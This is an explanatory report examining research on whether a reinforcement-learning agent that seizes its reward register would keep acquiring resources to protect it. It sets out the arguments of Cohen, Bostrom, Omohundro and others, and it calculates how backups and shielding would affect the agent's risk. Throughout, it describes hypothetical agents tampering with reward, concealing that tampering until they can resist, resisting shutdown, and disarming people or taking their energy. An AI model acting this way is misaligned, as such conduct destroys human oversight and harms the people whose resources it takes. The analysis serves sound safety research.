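# Whether an AI that has seized its reward signal would need ever more resources to protect it

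## What a reward register is and what securing it means

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent takes actions, observes what follows, and receives a number, its reward, that represents how well things are going. It learns from this to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to take control of the reward itself. In an article for The Conversation, they added that the agent would then compete with people for energy, which it would use to protect that control. It is still an open question whether this protective work would ever end, and what would be left for people if it did.

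The pathologist William Thompson posed a version of the underlying problem in 1933, when he asked how a doctor should assign two untested treatments to a population of patients to cure the most people. Each treatment is an action and each cure is a reward, and the doctor can learn which treatment works only by using both. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton began turning such problems into a general framework, reinforcement learning, in the early 1980s, according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM gave them its Turing Award for that work and described reinforcement learning as one of the most important approaches to building intelligent systems (ACM 2025). The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* credits it with the Go-playing program AlphaGo and with today's large reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem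 in steps before answering.

*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by Legg and Hutter (2006), sets out the framework in its barest form. Agent and environment exchange three signals: actions go out, observations and rewards come in. The agent's goal never changes, since it is always to collect as much reward as possible. What the agent has to learn is which events in the world cause reward to arrive. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent picks actions to maximise the expected value of

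r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The expected value is the average over everything that might happen, with likelier outcomes counting for more. γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now if γ is 0.99, and less than 0.003% if γ is 0.9. The discount rate expresses the same shrinkage per year. A long-horizon agent has a discount rate near zero, so rewards in the far future count nearly as much as rewards today. Cohen and his co-authors have such agents in mind, since a short-sighted one has little reason to guard anything for long. Words such as "want" and "care", when applied to an agent, are shorthand for this calculation.

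The reward register is the physical place where an agent's algorithm reads its reward, such as a memory cell or the reading of a camera. The reward always ends up there as a physical state, whether it comes from a person pressing a button or a program grading the agent's work.

### The magic box

Developers who want an agent to improve the world must measure how good the world is and get the agent to raise that measure. Cohen and his co-authors assume the first problem is solved. They imagine a magic box that always correctly displays the goodness of the world as a number between 0 and 1, a fraction of how good the world could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

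The agent now has to work out what its reward depends on. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. In the podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, Cohen calls these hypotheses the distal and proximal models. This report calls them the box model and the camera model. Both fit the agent's history perfectly, because nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

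The agent can run an experiment to tell the box model and the camera model apart. It arranges for a piece of paper with a different number on it to be placed between the box and the camera, and its next reward matches the number on the paper. This result contradicts the box model's prediction and confirms the camera model's, so from then on the agent's plans aim at the camera's reading, regardless of what the box displays or what state the world is in.

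The test was almost certain to come out this way, because a reward is a message about how good the world is, and the agent only ever receives the message. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may decide that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the humans, and that no observation can refute this. Better measurement does not help, since the example already assumes a box that measures perfectly.

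One of the interviewers suggested fixing this by holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this requires another signal, perhaps a button. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer camera model, in which reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He conceded that enough complications of this sort might lead the agent to abandon the camera model, and said he would be interested in people finding out whether they do.

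### Six conditions

The conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen lists in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. They are restated below in terms of the magic box.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts rationally on that understanding.
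3. The agent probably has no strong built-in bias against the camera model and in favour of the box model.
4. An experiment that separates the two models is possible, and it costs little whichever model is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably bring it about.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in a game that it is possible to win.

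The opponents in the last condition are people, who would try to stop an agent from taking over its reward. A program that only plays chess probably fails the condition about bias, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler idea for it than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer holds a memory cell that records my wins". Cohen expects the condition to hold for agents that work in the wider world, because they must model cameras and computers anyway.

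His essay also estimates how likely the conditions are to fail for the very advanced agents that developers might run without trying to avoid this problem. He deliberately tilted these odds towards optimism. He put a 40% chance on the condition about rational learning failing for at least 40% of those agents, and a 5% chance on the condition about winning games failing for at least 1% of them. He gave a 10% chance to the best case, in which every such agent breaks at least one condition. These are one author's guesses, but they show where he thinks the argument is weakest.

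Other researchers doubt that training produces agents that pursue reward. Cohen's interviewers raised a post by Alex Turner, who they said argues that training uses reward to select among behaviours and that the resulting program need not aim at reward. Cohen replied with the example of an agent placed in one unfamiliar video game after another. He argued that it can do well only if it works out what raises the score and then pursues it. The need for protection arises only if he is right about at least some agents and those agents have the means to act.

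### Seizing and securing

Seizing the register means gaining control of its value, so that the value no longer depends on what humans wanted to reward. Securing it means lowering the chance that anything later changes the value, destroys the register or cuts its power. For example, a student who alters a grade in the school's computer has seized the grade. Securing it would also require keeping the teacher from noticing and the school from restoring yesterday's backup, which may take much longer.

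Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) drew the same distinction mathematically. It started with AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, and gave it a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its inputs before they arrive. A reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It does this at the latest when its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the reward it expects per step without the box. This threshold is about 67% for an agent that expects 0.5 and about 91% for one that expects 0.9, because the second agent has more to lose if it is wrong.

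An immortal agent that has seized its reward signal needs to do nothing more. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's code. In the case they work through, the program either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" whose reward is always 0. Reward is then 1 for exactly as long as the original code survives, so the agent's best course is the same as that of a "survival agent", which they define as one whose only task is to keep its code intact. They present this as an argument from a special case and expect agents that have to learn about their world to behave similarly. The argument is good evidence that the agent would have a motive to protect its code, but it doesn't show how much protection the agent would seek, because the model includes no energy or matter for it to use.

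In the interview, one of the hosts suggested that an agent clever enough to take over the world could more easily hack its own computer and fix the relevant memory cell at its maximum. Cohen agreed that the hack is easier but said it would not be enough, because the agent would still predict that people would notice and shut the machine down the next day. They might also overwrite the cell or run a different program on the same computer. Accidents can do equal damage, and the researchers' article in The Conversation mentions asteroids and cosmic rays alongside human interference.

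*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assigns shutdown a value of zero, because no reward arrives afterwards. An agent that maximises reward therefore resists shutdown whenever it expects more than zero reward from carrying on. Seizing the register strengthens this incentive, because an agent with its register fixed at 1 loses twice as much for each step it is switched off as an agent that earns 0.5 per step.

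The agent's expected total reward also depends on its hazard rate, the chance per year that it loses the register. If the hazard rate is a steady one in ten and the agent does not discount future reward, it can expect about ten years of full reward. At one in a thousand, it can expect about a thousand years. The register reads 1 in both cases, so the whole difference comes from how secure the register is.

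An agent may even have to secure its reward before tampering with it. If it visibly tampers while people can still switch it off, they may do so. In the interview, Cohen expects a capable long-horizon agent to avoid that risk by doing nothing people would recognise as tampering until it had the power to resist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also points out that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans. Until then, attacking the people who run the power stations would raise the hazard rate.

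### Three ways acquisition could stop

An agent that secures its register acquires things: electricity, spare parts, land, perhaps weapons. It could stop acquiring them for any of three reasons.

**Satiation** is stopping because the agent wants nothing more. A diner who has eaten enough leaves the rest of the bread, even though it is free.

The **balance point** comes when the next protective step would add as much risk or burden as it removes. A homeowner might put four locks on the front door but not a fifth, because the family would have to unlock all of them to escape a fire.

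**Exhaustion** means stopping because no reachable resources are left. For example, a family in a snowbound cabin stops burning logs when the shed is empty, but would burn more if there were more.

The three can look alike from outside because each has stopped acquiring more. Offering them extra supplies would show the difference. The diner would decline more bread, the householder might accept a better lock if it opened instantly from the inside, and the family would take more logs and burn them.

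An agent whose reward register already reads 1, the maximum, can still gain from protecting it further. The agent maximises expected reward over the whole future, and that total grows whenever the hazard rate falls. Satiation would require another condition, such as a discount rate high enough to make the later years negligible, or a design under which the agent stops seeking protection once the register is safe enough.

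Cohen came close to describing a balance point when an interviewer asked why the agent would not alter its own code. He said that once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, actions nobody has tried, such as taking apart the computer it runs on, become less attractive because they might go wrong. But he was talking about the agent's own machinery, and the same caution need not apply to building another power plant of a familiar type.

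Cohen and his co-authors expect exhaustion, because they hold that more energy can always lower the risk a little further. Exhaustion would spare people only if the things they depend on were out of the agent's reach, which the conditions about capability make unlikely. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of food. People would like to use some energy to grow it, and the agent could use the same energy for its defences. The question is whether satiation, a balance point or exhaustion would stop the agent before it has taken what humans live on.

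## The case that protection never ends

The case that Cohen and his co-authors make for exhaustion comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Reward has a ceiling. Once the register reads 1, no action can make it read higher, so the agent can do better only by raising the chance that it keeps reading 1.
2. That chance never reaches 100%.
3. Some further use of energy always raises it, if only slightly.
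4. Spending energy costs the agent nothing in itself.
5. Therefore, however much protection the agent already has, it prefers to add more.

The ceiling on reward matters because an agent that could still earn more would have to divide its energy between earning reward and guarding the register. Once the register reads 1, the maximum, the agent can use all its spare energy to guard it.

The agent's chance of keeping control of the register stays below 100% because it cannot observe the future. A part might wear out in a way the agent has never seen, or people it believed powerless might regain access.

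The premise about further uses of energy comes from the researchers' article in The Conversation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes what the energy might be used for in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). He expects a self-protecting system to harden its hardware, store its data several times over with error detection, and defend itself against intruders and deception. He also expects it to spread its data and copies over different places, because damage is usually local. None of these measures has an obvious stopping point, since a wall can always be thicker and copies can always be further apart.

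Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, unless its designers took special precautions. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

The words "in itself" matter in the premise about cost because the agent still has good reason not to waste energy. Any energy it uses to track comets is unavailable for shielding. Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, the agent should divide a resource so that the last unit does equal good in every use. If a joule would do more good in the shielding than in the telescopes, the agent moves it to the shielding. This principle covers how the agent divides the resources it has, but it doesn't limit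 how much the agent acquires, because all the competing uses are forms of protection.

The agent might also save energy instead of using it. If it expects to need power in a million years, it could store fuel now and burn very little. Anyone else who wanted that fuel would still be unable to use it.

### A million years of reward

In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts proposed a more modest plan, in which the agent could seal off its surroundings, show the camera plenty of pieces of paper and keep people from interfering. Cohen answered, "But what if a comet comes?"

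The host replied that there must be some trade-off between the defence and the resources it uses. Cohen said that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent, which picks the actions that maximise reward. For example, he said, the agent will take an action that raises the chance of maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷.

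In other words, the chance of failure falls from one in a million to one in ten million. A failure could cost the agent at most the whole million years, so its expected loss is at most

1,000,000 years × 1/1,000,000 = 1 year of reward.

After the improvement, the expected loss is at most 0.1 year, so the agent has gained up to 0.9 year. The gain is probably smaller, because the agent loses only the remaining years if a failure comes partway through the period. If a failure is equally likely at any time, it removes half the period on average, and the gain is 0.45 year, or a little over five months.

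The same calculation shows what further improvements would be worth.

| Chance of losing the register | Expected loss, at most | Gain over the row above, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 year | – |
| 1 in 10 million | 37 days | 329 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 3.7 days | 33 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 9 hours | 3.3 days |

Each tenfold cut in the risk is worth a tenth as much as the one before. If the agent starts from a risk of one in a million, all the protection it could add is worth at most one year in a million, or about half a minute per year. Most people would stop long before that point because they have other uses for their time and money. The agent in Cohen's example has no other use for its resources, and the gain in the last column never reaches zero.

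A developer might try to give the agent a reason to stop by subtracting a little reward for each unit of energy it uses, which would be easy to do during training. But the subtraction reaches the agent through the register, and an agent that has seized the register can hold it at 1 however much energy it uses. The penalty would still work after the seizure only if the agent's planning counted energy separately from reward.

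### Infrastructure profusion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of maximising its future reward signal. The AI gains enough power that nobody can stop it, which he calls a decisive strategic advantage, and then fixes the signal at its maximum strength. Bostrom calls this wireheading.

Bostrom points out that even a heroin addict takes steps to secure the next supply, so a wireheaded AI need not lose interest in the outside world. Receiving the reward may take up very little of the AI's time or intelligence, which leaves the rest free for other work. Since the AI values only reward, it would use this spare capacity to make the signal stronger or longer-lasting, or to reduce the risk of a disruption. If the reward register already reads 1, its maximum, the AI can only prolong the signal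 or protect it.

According to Bostrom, the AI has a reason to use additional resources as long as it can think of a use with "a nonzero positive effect" on its future reward. His example is an extra backup system, which could always provide another layer of defence. Even if the AI ran out of ideas for reducing the risk directly, he adds, it could build more computers to search for new ones.

This reply makes the premise about further uses of energy much harder to reject. To refute it, a critic must now show either that the agent would be certain no better defence remained to be discovered, or that the search would do more harm than good. It is no longer enough to show that a tenth wall would add no protection beyond the first nine.

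Bostrom calls this outcome **infrastructure profusion**: an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal and, as a side effect, prevents humanity from achieving what it could have achieved. He concludes that even a goal that seems self-limiting, such as wireheading, leads to unlimited expansion if the agent maximises utility (a score for how well things go by its own goal) and has a decisive strategic advantage.

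Bostrom then considers a more limited goal, making at least one million paperclips. He argues that the AI would still have a reason to continue after reaching that number. A sensible Bayesian agent, meaning one that updates its probabilities as evidence arrives, "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the possibility that it has failed, because its senses might be wrong. Making more paperclips reduces the chance of failure by a microscopic amount, and he says there is "nothing to be lost" by continuing.

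If its goal were changed to making exactly one million paperclips, the AI would stop making them at that number but would keep working. It could recount its paperclips and inspect each one for defects. It could also build an unlimited number of computers to check its own reasoning, in case it had hallucinated the paperclips or falsely remembered making them. Bostrom thinks a target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, fails for the same reason.

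An agent with a reward register is in a harder position than the paperclip maker, which may have finished its task and lack only certainty that it has. The agent has not finished until the last reward arrives, and even if it knew everything about the present, it could not be sure of future rewards.

Bostrom also considers an AI that stops searching once it finds a plan with at least a 95% chance of success. A single factory would probably be enough to reach 95%. He objects that the first plan the AI finds might be the one most likely to succeed, which would also pass the test and still consume everything. This is a good reason not to rely on such a design for safety, but it doesn't show that the AI would usually expand. The case for endless protection is much weaker for an AI that accepts a "good enough" plan than for one that maximises its chance of success.

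The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's chapter in 2014 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, was unsure what to make of these replies. He thought Bostrom seemed to treat the risk as significant no matter how far-fetched the possibilities became. Danaher added that outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable once an advanced AI exists, and that it is hard to say what standard to judge them by.

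Bostrom allows that an AI might halt if it had a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalised wide-ranging effects on the world. In a note, he adds that some reinforcement-learning designs might end in "safe incapacitation" when the AI discovers wireheading. He doesn't explain how, but the AI might overwrite the part of its program that compares plans, so that every plan receives the same top score. Guarding the register would then score no higher than doing nothing. Bostrom warns that relying on such an outcome could easily go wrong.

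### Three routes to endless demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to AIs with many goals in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start with people, whose wish for oxygen ends when they have enough. A scuba diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but few people keep a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters at home. The wish for wealth or for a better world may never end, and a person who has both kinds of wish is insatiable overall.

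The same would be true of an AI that could satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways in which a single remaining item could make it want everything else as well:

- One of its goals never satiates, so more is always better.
- It can never be certain that it has achieved one of its goals, so it spends resources on pushing the probability ever closer to 100%.
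- It wants to defend one thing until the end of time, so it gathers matter and builds defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now.

Because reward has a maximum, an agent that wants only for a register to read 1 would not need ever more resources to increase its reward. But uncertainty about whether the register is secure, and the need to defend it permanently, would still be enough to make the agent's demand for resources endless.

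Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that cares only about painting one particular car red. Painting the car would take very little energy, but the AI could probably find ways to use more by making sure that the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

The car is a close match for a reward register, since both are physical objects that the AI wants to keep in a certain state. How much defence the car needs depends on whether the goal requires it to stay red. If it only has to be red once, the AI has no reason to guard it afterwards, although it may keep checking whether it succeeded. If it has to be red at every moment, guarding it is part of the job. A long-horizon agent's reward is like the second case, because the agent collects the maximum reward only if the register reads 1 at every step.

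Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that satisfying a limited goal may still take a very large amount of resources. An AI might be content with a single solar system or galaxy and have no use for a second. But if it started with this solar system, its satiation would do little to help the people living here.

They argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy. This is plausible, but a messy set of goals is also more likely to include one that counts against expansion, such as a slight dislike of using energy or of disturbing things. Such a dislike might not outweigh an insatiable goal, but it would give the AI a reason against adding more protection, and the argument from the four premises depends on the AI having no such reason.

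### What a small cost would change

The four premises show that the agent prefers more protection to less, but not how strongly. A thirsty person offered two glasses of water will take the one with an extra drop, but wouldn't cross the street for that drop. Similarly, an agent might take all the energy it could get without effort, but stop looking for more as soon as the search became slightly inconvenient.

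Cohen's million-year example shows how much depends on the agent giving up no reward at all for extra protection. Suppose instead that it gives up the equivalent of one day's reward for each tenfold cut in risk. From a starting risk of one in a million, the first three cuts are worth up to 329, 33 and 3.3 days of reward. The fourth is worth about eight hours at most, so the agent stops after three cuts, at a risk of one in a billion.

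If the agent gives up the equivalent of only one second of reward for each cut, it makes eight cuts and stops at one in 100 trillion. The loss per cut is 86,400 times smaller, but the agent makes only five more cuts. Any fixed loss, however small, would eventually exceed the shrinking gain from another cut, and the agent would stop. Nobody knows whether eight cuts would take one power plant or a continent's worth of them, so this doesn't guarantee that the agent would stop early enough for people.

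Developers could try to build in a penalty for using resources. In *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion thread from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter suggested limiting the energy an AI may use or the matter it may move. The commenter said the limit would "somehow" have to include all activity under the AI's control, and was not sure it would make the AI much safer. Deciding what to include is very difficult, because an AI that disliked using energy could have another machine use it instead, unless its dislike extended to everything it caused. Omohundro described a similar loophole in his talk, in which an AI with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code might build other agents to run the changed code for it.

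Another commenter in the thread objected that no one would pay the electricity bill for an AI that never stopped optimising. This constrains an agent that depends on its owners for power, but only until the agent controls the power stations.

The agent's own defences might also be dangerous to it. A weapon that guards the register might hit it by mistake, and a machine clever enough to run the defences might turn against the agent. Bostrom makes a related point in his notes about a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world. A singleton might decline to develop a technology that took too many resources for what it would achieve, or one that could threaten its own stability. This danger is a better reason to expect a balance point than a dislike of spending energy, which would have to be designed into the agent. An agent that cares only about its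 register already has reason to avoid a defence that endangers it.

But an agent that judged new weapons too risky could still stockpile fuel or add another layer of ordinary shielding. It would stop acquiring energy only if every remaining use were also too risky, and if taking and guarding the extra resources were more dangerous than leaving them alone.

Rival agents could make expansion dangerous, since one agent's defenses might look like a threat to another. When interviewers asked Cohen about two equally advanced agents, he expected them to cooperate in securing both their rewards. He said most of what they built would be useful to both, and gave a comet deflection system as an example. His argument works for comets, which threaten both agents' reward registers equally, but it is less convincing for weapons, which either agent could later turn on the other.

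The calculation with small costs also relied on Cohen's limit of a million years. Without such a limit, each tenfold cut in a steady hazard rate multiplies the expected years of reward by ten for an agent that does not discount future reward, so a million years becomes ten million and then a hundred million. Because the gain grows with each cut, a fixed cost per cut would never stop the agent from making another.

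The AI could still have reason to stop adding protection, but only if the resources required grew faster than the gains. If each tenfold cut in the hazard rate took more than ten times the resources of the last, the burden would eventually outweigh the benefit. Whether the requirement grows that quickly depends on physical facts that the four premises don't specify, including how much each additional copy of the register lowers the risk of losing every copy.

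## The case that a limited defence is nearly enough

The resources the agent needs for protection depend largely on how quickly extra copies of the register reduce the chance of losing all of them. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) studied this in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, for people who want to live forever and for anything else that can survive as a copy, including information. Their paper is not about AI, but a reward register fits its assumptions if a copy is as good as the original. Their result suggests that a small defence that grows very slowly could give the agent nearly all the security available.

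### What each extra copy is worth

Suppose the agent keeps N copies, each with the same chance μ of failing in any year, independently of the others. At the end of each year, it replaces any that failed. It loses everything only if all N copies fail in the same year, which has probability μ^N.

At μ = 0.01, a copy fails about once a century. The agent's prospects with a fixed number of copies are then as follows.

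| Copies | Chance of losing all in a year | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 37% | practically 0 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 99.99% | 90% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

An agent with six copies has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing its reward within a million years. Cohen's million-year example starts from that risk, and he said the agent would act to cut it tenfold. A seventh copy would cut it a hundredfold. Even if each copy were a data centre with its own power station, seven would leave people with nearly all the energy they use now.

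Each copy multiplies the expected years of reward by a hundred and takes no more resources than the one before, so an agent that doesn't discount future reward always has a reason to make another. But making more copies would take very few resources, and this is the objection to the case for endless protection.

### How fast the number must grow

No fixed number of copies lasts forever. With six copies, the chance of lasting a trillion years is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. To have any chance of lasting forever, the agent must keep adding copies so that its yearly risk keeps falling.

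If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, the chance of lasting forever is

P = (1 − μ^N(1)) × (1 − μ^N(2)) × (1 − μ^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero if the yearly risks add up to a finite total over the whole future, and falls to zero if they don't. An endless list of numbers can have a finite total if the numbers shrink fast enough. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 1.65, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any limit.

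Sandberg and Armstrong proved that logarithmic growth is fast enough. They set N(t) = log_a(t), so the agent adds one copy each time its age multiplies by a. The risk in year t is then μ^(log_a t), or t^(log_a μ). These risks have a finite total if the exponent is below −1, which holds when a is between 1 and 1/μ. At μ = 0.01, the upper limit for a is 100. An agent that adds a copy each time its age grows tenfold therefore has a chance of lasting forever, while one that waits for its age to grow a hundredfold is certain to lose everything eventually.

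If the agent starts with one copy and follows the tenfold schedule, it has N(t) = 1 + log₁₀(t) copies in year t. The risk in year t is then 0.01/t², which is 1% in the first year, 1 in 10,000 in the tenth and 1 in a million in the hundredth. The agent's chance of lasting forever is about 98.4%. It has two copies after ten years, ten after a billion years and eleven after ten billion years.

This calculation allows fractions of a copy. If the agent rounds down to whole copies, its chance of lasting forever falls to about 90.4%, almost entirely because it has only one copy for the first nine years. Starting with two copies raises the chance to 99.9%, and the agent then has eleven copies after a billion years.

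A few spare copies at the start can help more than an enormous number later. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) considered someone who stores data on a hard drive, adds another drive every year and rebuilds any that fail. Even if each drive had a 50% chance of failing each year, the data would have a 29% chance of lasting forever. He calculated that this equals the chance of surviving 1.79 years at the first year's risk. If each drive had a 1% chance of failing each year, the data would have about a 99% chance of lasting forever. But this plan requires a billion drives after a billion years, and it still does slightly worse than the plan that ends up with eleven copies, because it starts with only one.

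In the Hear This Idea interview, a host asked whether the argument depends on an agent that adds up all its rewards, and Cohen suggested that an agent maximising its average reward would behave in much the same way. Over an endless future, that average is 1 if the register lasts forever and 0 if it doesn't, so the agent values a plan at exactly the register's chance of lasting forever. The plan that starts with two copies already achieves 99.9% of the best possible score. Starting with six would reduce the chance of ever losing the reward to about one in 100 billion, and the agent would have 15 copies after a billion years.

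The agent must also replace the copies that fail. Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for the rate of copying treats μ as the share of copies that survive each period, but elsewhere in their paper μ is the chance of failure. At μ = 0.01, the formula would require each copy to become about a hundred copies every year. The share that survives is actually 1 − μ, so the surviving copies have to multiply by only a little more than 1/(1 − μ), or about 1.01. An agent with ten copies would build a replacement about once a decade.

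### Five copies for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden made a similar estimate using the failure rate of real computer memory. He co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, a report on whether advanced AI could keep institutions and their goals unchanged for very long periods. In an online discussion of the report, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data (about eight million billion bits) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of an error.

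Finnveden assumed that a bit of memory has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day. To correct errors, a computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value once a day. A bit stored only once has a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. Over the same period, a petabyte of data would still pick up around a million errors with three copies of every bit, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of containing none.

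Keeping five copies of each bit protects against stray bit flips but not against an earthquake or an accidental deletion, so Finnveden added backups in different places. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and someone restores lost data within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that five sites will never all lose their data at once in a billion years. Storing five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

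The reader wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96% of its storage on backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden replied that it might if it protected all its data this way, but that protecting a few crucial files would take few resources. A reward register is a very small file. By the same arithmetic, three copies of a 64-bit number have about a 1 in 60 million chance of an uncorrected error in a billion years. The program that reads the register is much larger, but it could easily fit in a petabyte.

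Finnveden's estimate assumes a functioning civilisation that supplies the electricity and replaces worn-out hardware. An agent that had pushed people aside would have to run the mines, factories and power stations itself. This industry would probably use far more energy than the storage, and the number of copies is a poor guide to its size.

### Copies that fail together

The agent can't assume that its copies fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong give the example of copies that are all kept around the same unstable star, and point out that a large collection of backups might attract terrorists.

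Sandberg and Armstrong consider a simple case in which a fixed share of the copies always survive or fail together, so that the whole group protects the agent no better than one copy would. If half the copies are in the group, the agent needs 18 copies to be as safe as with ten independent ones. If 90% are, it needs 90. They also consider an agent that has to square the number of copies, which would mean 100 instead of ten. All of these numbers are small for a billion-year-old agent.

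The number becomes large only if the copies are very closely linked. If the agent needs ten times as many real copies to get the benefit of each additional independent one, then after a billion years it would need a billion copies instead of ten. Whether a small defence is nearly enough therefore depends on how well the agent can separate its copies.

A common-mode risk affects every copy at once, so adding copies doesn't reduce it. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to matter more in practice than the chance that all the copies fail separately in the same period. Some of these risks are internal, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces failed copies. The agent could run several independent replacement systems, and another system to replace any that broke. But it can't protect against outside dangers this way, and Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that beyond a certain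 point more copies don't help.

For example, suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a single event destroys every copy. However many copies the agent has, it can expect at most a billion years of reward. At μ = 0.01, a seventh copy adds about a million years to its expected total, an eighth about 10,000 years, a ninth about a century and a tenth about one year. If the agent had to give up the equivalent of two years of reward for each copy, it would stop at nine. Without the common-mode risk, giving up a fixed amount of reward per copy would never make it stop.

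The agent could also stop adding copies and work on the common-mode risk. Eubanks shows that if there is any constant yearly chance of losing every copy, such as from a giant comet hitting the planet, the chance of lasting forever is zero. He concludes that a plan for permanent survival must eliminate every constant risk of this kind and leave only risks that keep declining. The theorem about copies doesn't cover how much energy that would take, which would depend on the dangers themselves and on the physical limits to what anyone can build.

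People are also a common-mode risk, because a government that found one copy of the register and wanted to shut the agent down would look for the others and know what to look for. A coordinated search could threaten ten data centres in ten countries at once, even if their risks of fire were almost independent. The agent could reduce this risk by disarming people or cutting off their communications, which might take very little energy and still do enormous harm.

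Sandberg and Armstrong conclude only that a drastic reduction in long-term risk does not "necessarily" require enormous resources. Their proof supports this for copies that fail independently or are only loosely linked. It does not show whether an agent could reduce its common-mode risks with as few resources.

### Whether a copy counts

The calculations so far assume that the agent loses nothing as long as one copy survives. Eubanks observes that the owner of an original oil painting would still lose it if only a perfect replica survived. A reward register could be like the painting or like a computer file, for which any copy will do, depending on what the agent has learned to treat as its reward.

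In the magic-box example, the agent might aim at the reading of one particular camera, at the signal in the wire behind it, or at the value in the memory cell that its algorithm reads. It could test these possibilities by experiment, much as it did with the piece of paper. If it replaces the camera with another and rewards still arrive, it didn't need the original camera. It could test the memory cell by having its program moved to a different computer. If rewards still arrive, the agent has evidence that any computer running its program would work. An agent whose developers often moved it between machines might already have learned this.

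But no experiment can completely settle whether a backup's rewards count as the original's own. While both are running, the original never receives the backup's rewards. If the original is destroyed, it isn't there to find out. The backup would remember being the original and keep collecting reward, but that doesn't establish whether the original should value this outcome in advance. Two agents with identical experience could therefore disagree about whether a backup is worth building.

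If an agent treats one particular memory cell as irreplaceable, backups of the cell are useless to it, and it can only shield and repair the original. It could still duplicate the power supplies, guards and repair machines around the cell. It could also tolerate brief errors. If a cosmic ray changes the value and a repair system restores it a second later, the agent loses one second of reward, whereas the survival calculations are about permanent losses.

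The risk of permanently losing a single cell would have to fall over time, as the risk of losing every copy did. If the risk in year t were 0.01/t², the cell would have the same 98.4% chance of lasting forever without backups. Sandberg and Armstrong note more generally that copies are unnecessary if the risk falls faster than 1/t, and that one backup is enough if it falls exactly as 1/t.

It is much less clear how the agent could make the risk to a single object fall so quickly. After a billion years, the yearly risk would have to be 1 in 10²⁰. Twenty layers of shielding would be enough if each stopped nine-tenths of the threats that got through the one before. But anything that breaks through 19 layers is likely to be extremely powerful and will probably break through the twentieth too. Layers around one object are more likely to fail together than copies in distant places, so the agent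 might need far more than 20.

Eubanks compares a population of many varied copies with what he calls a single intelligent system, which survives by predicting danger. He imagines an environment that is safe on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999 and its odd multiples. In a varied population, some members happen to sit out turn 999, and they survive to multiply again. A single system would not survive a mistake, so it must work out the exception in advance.

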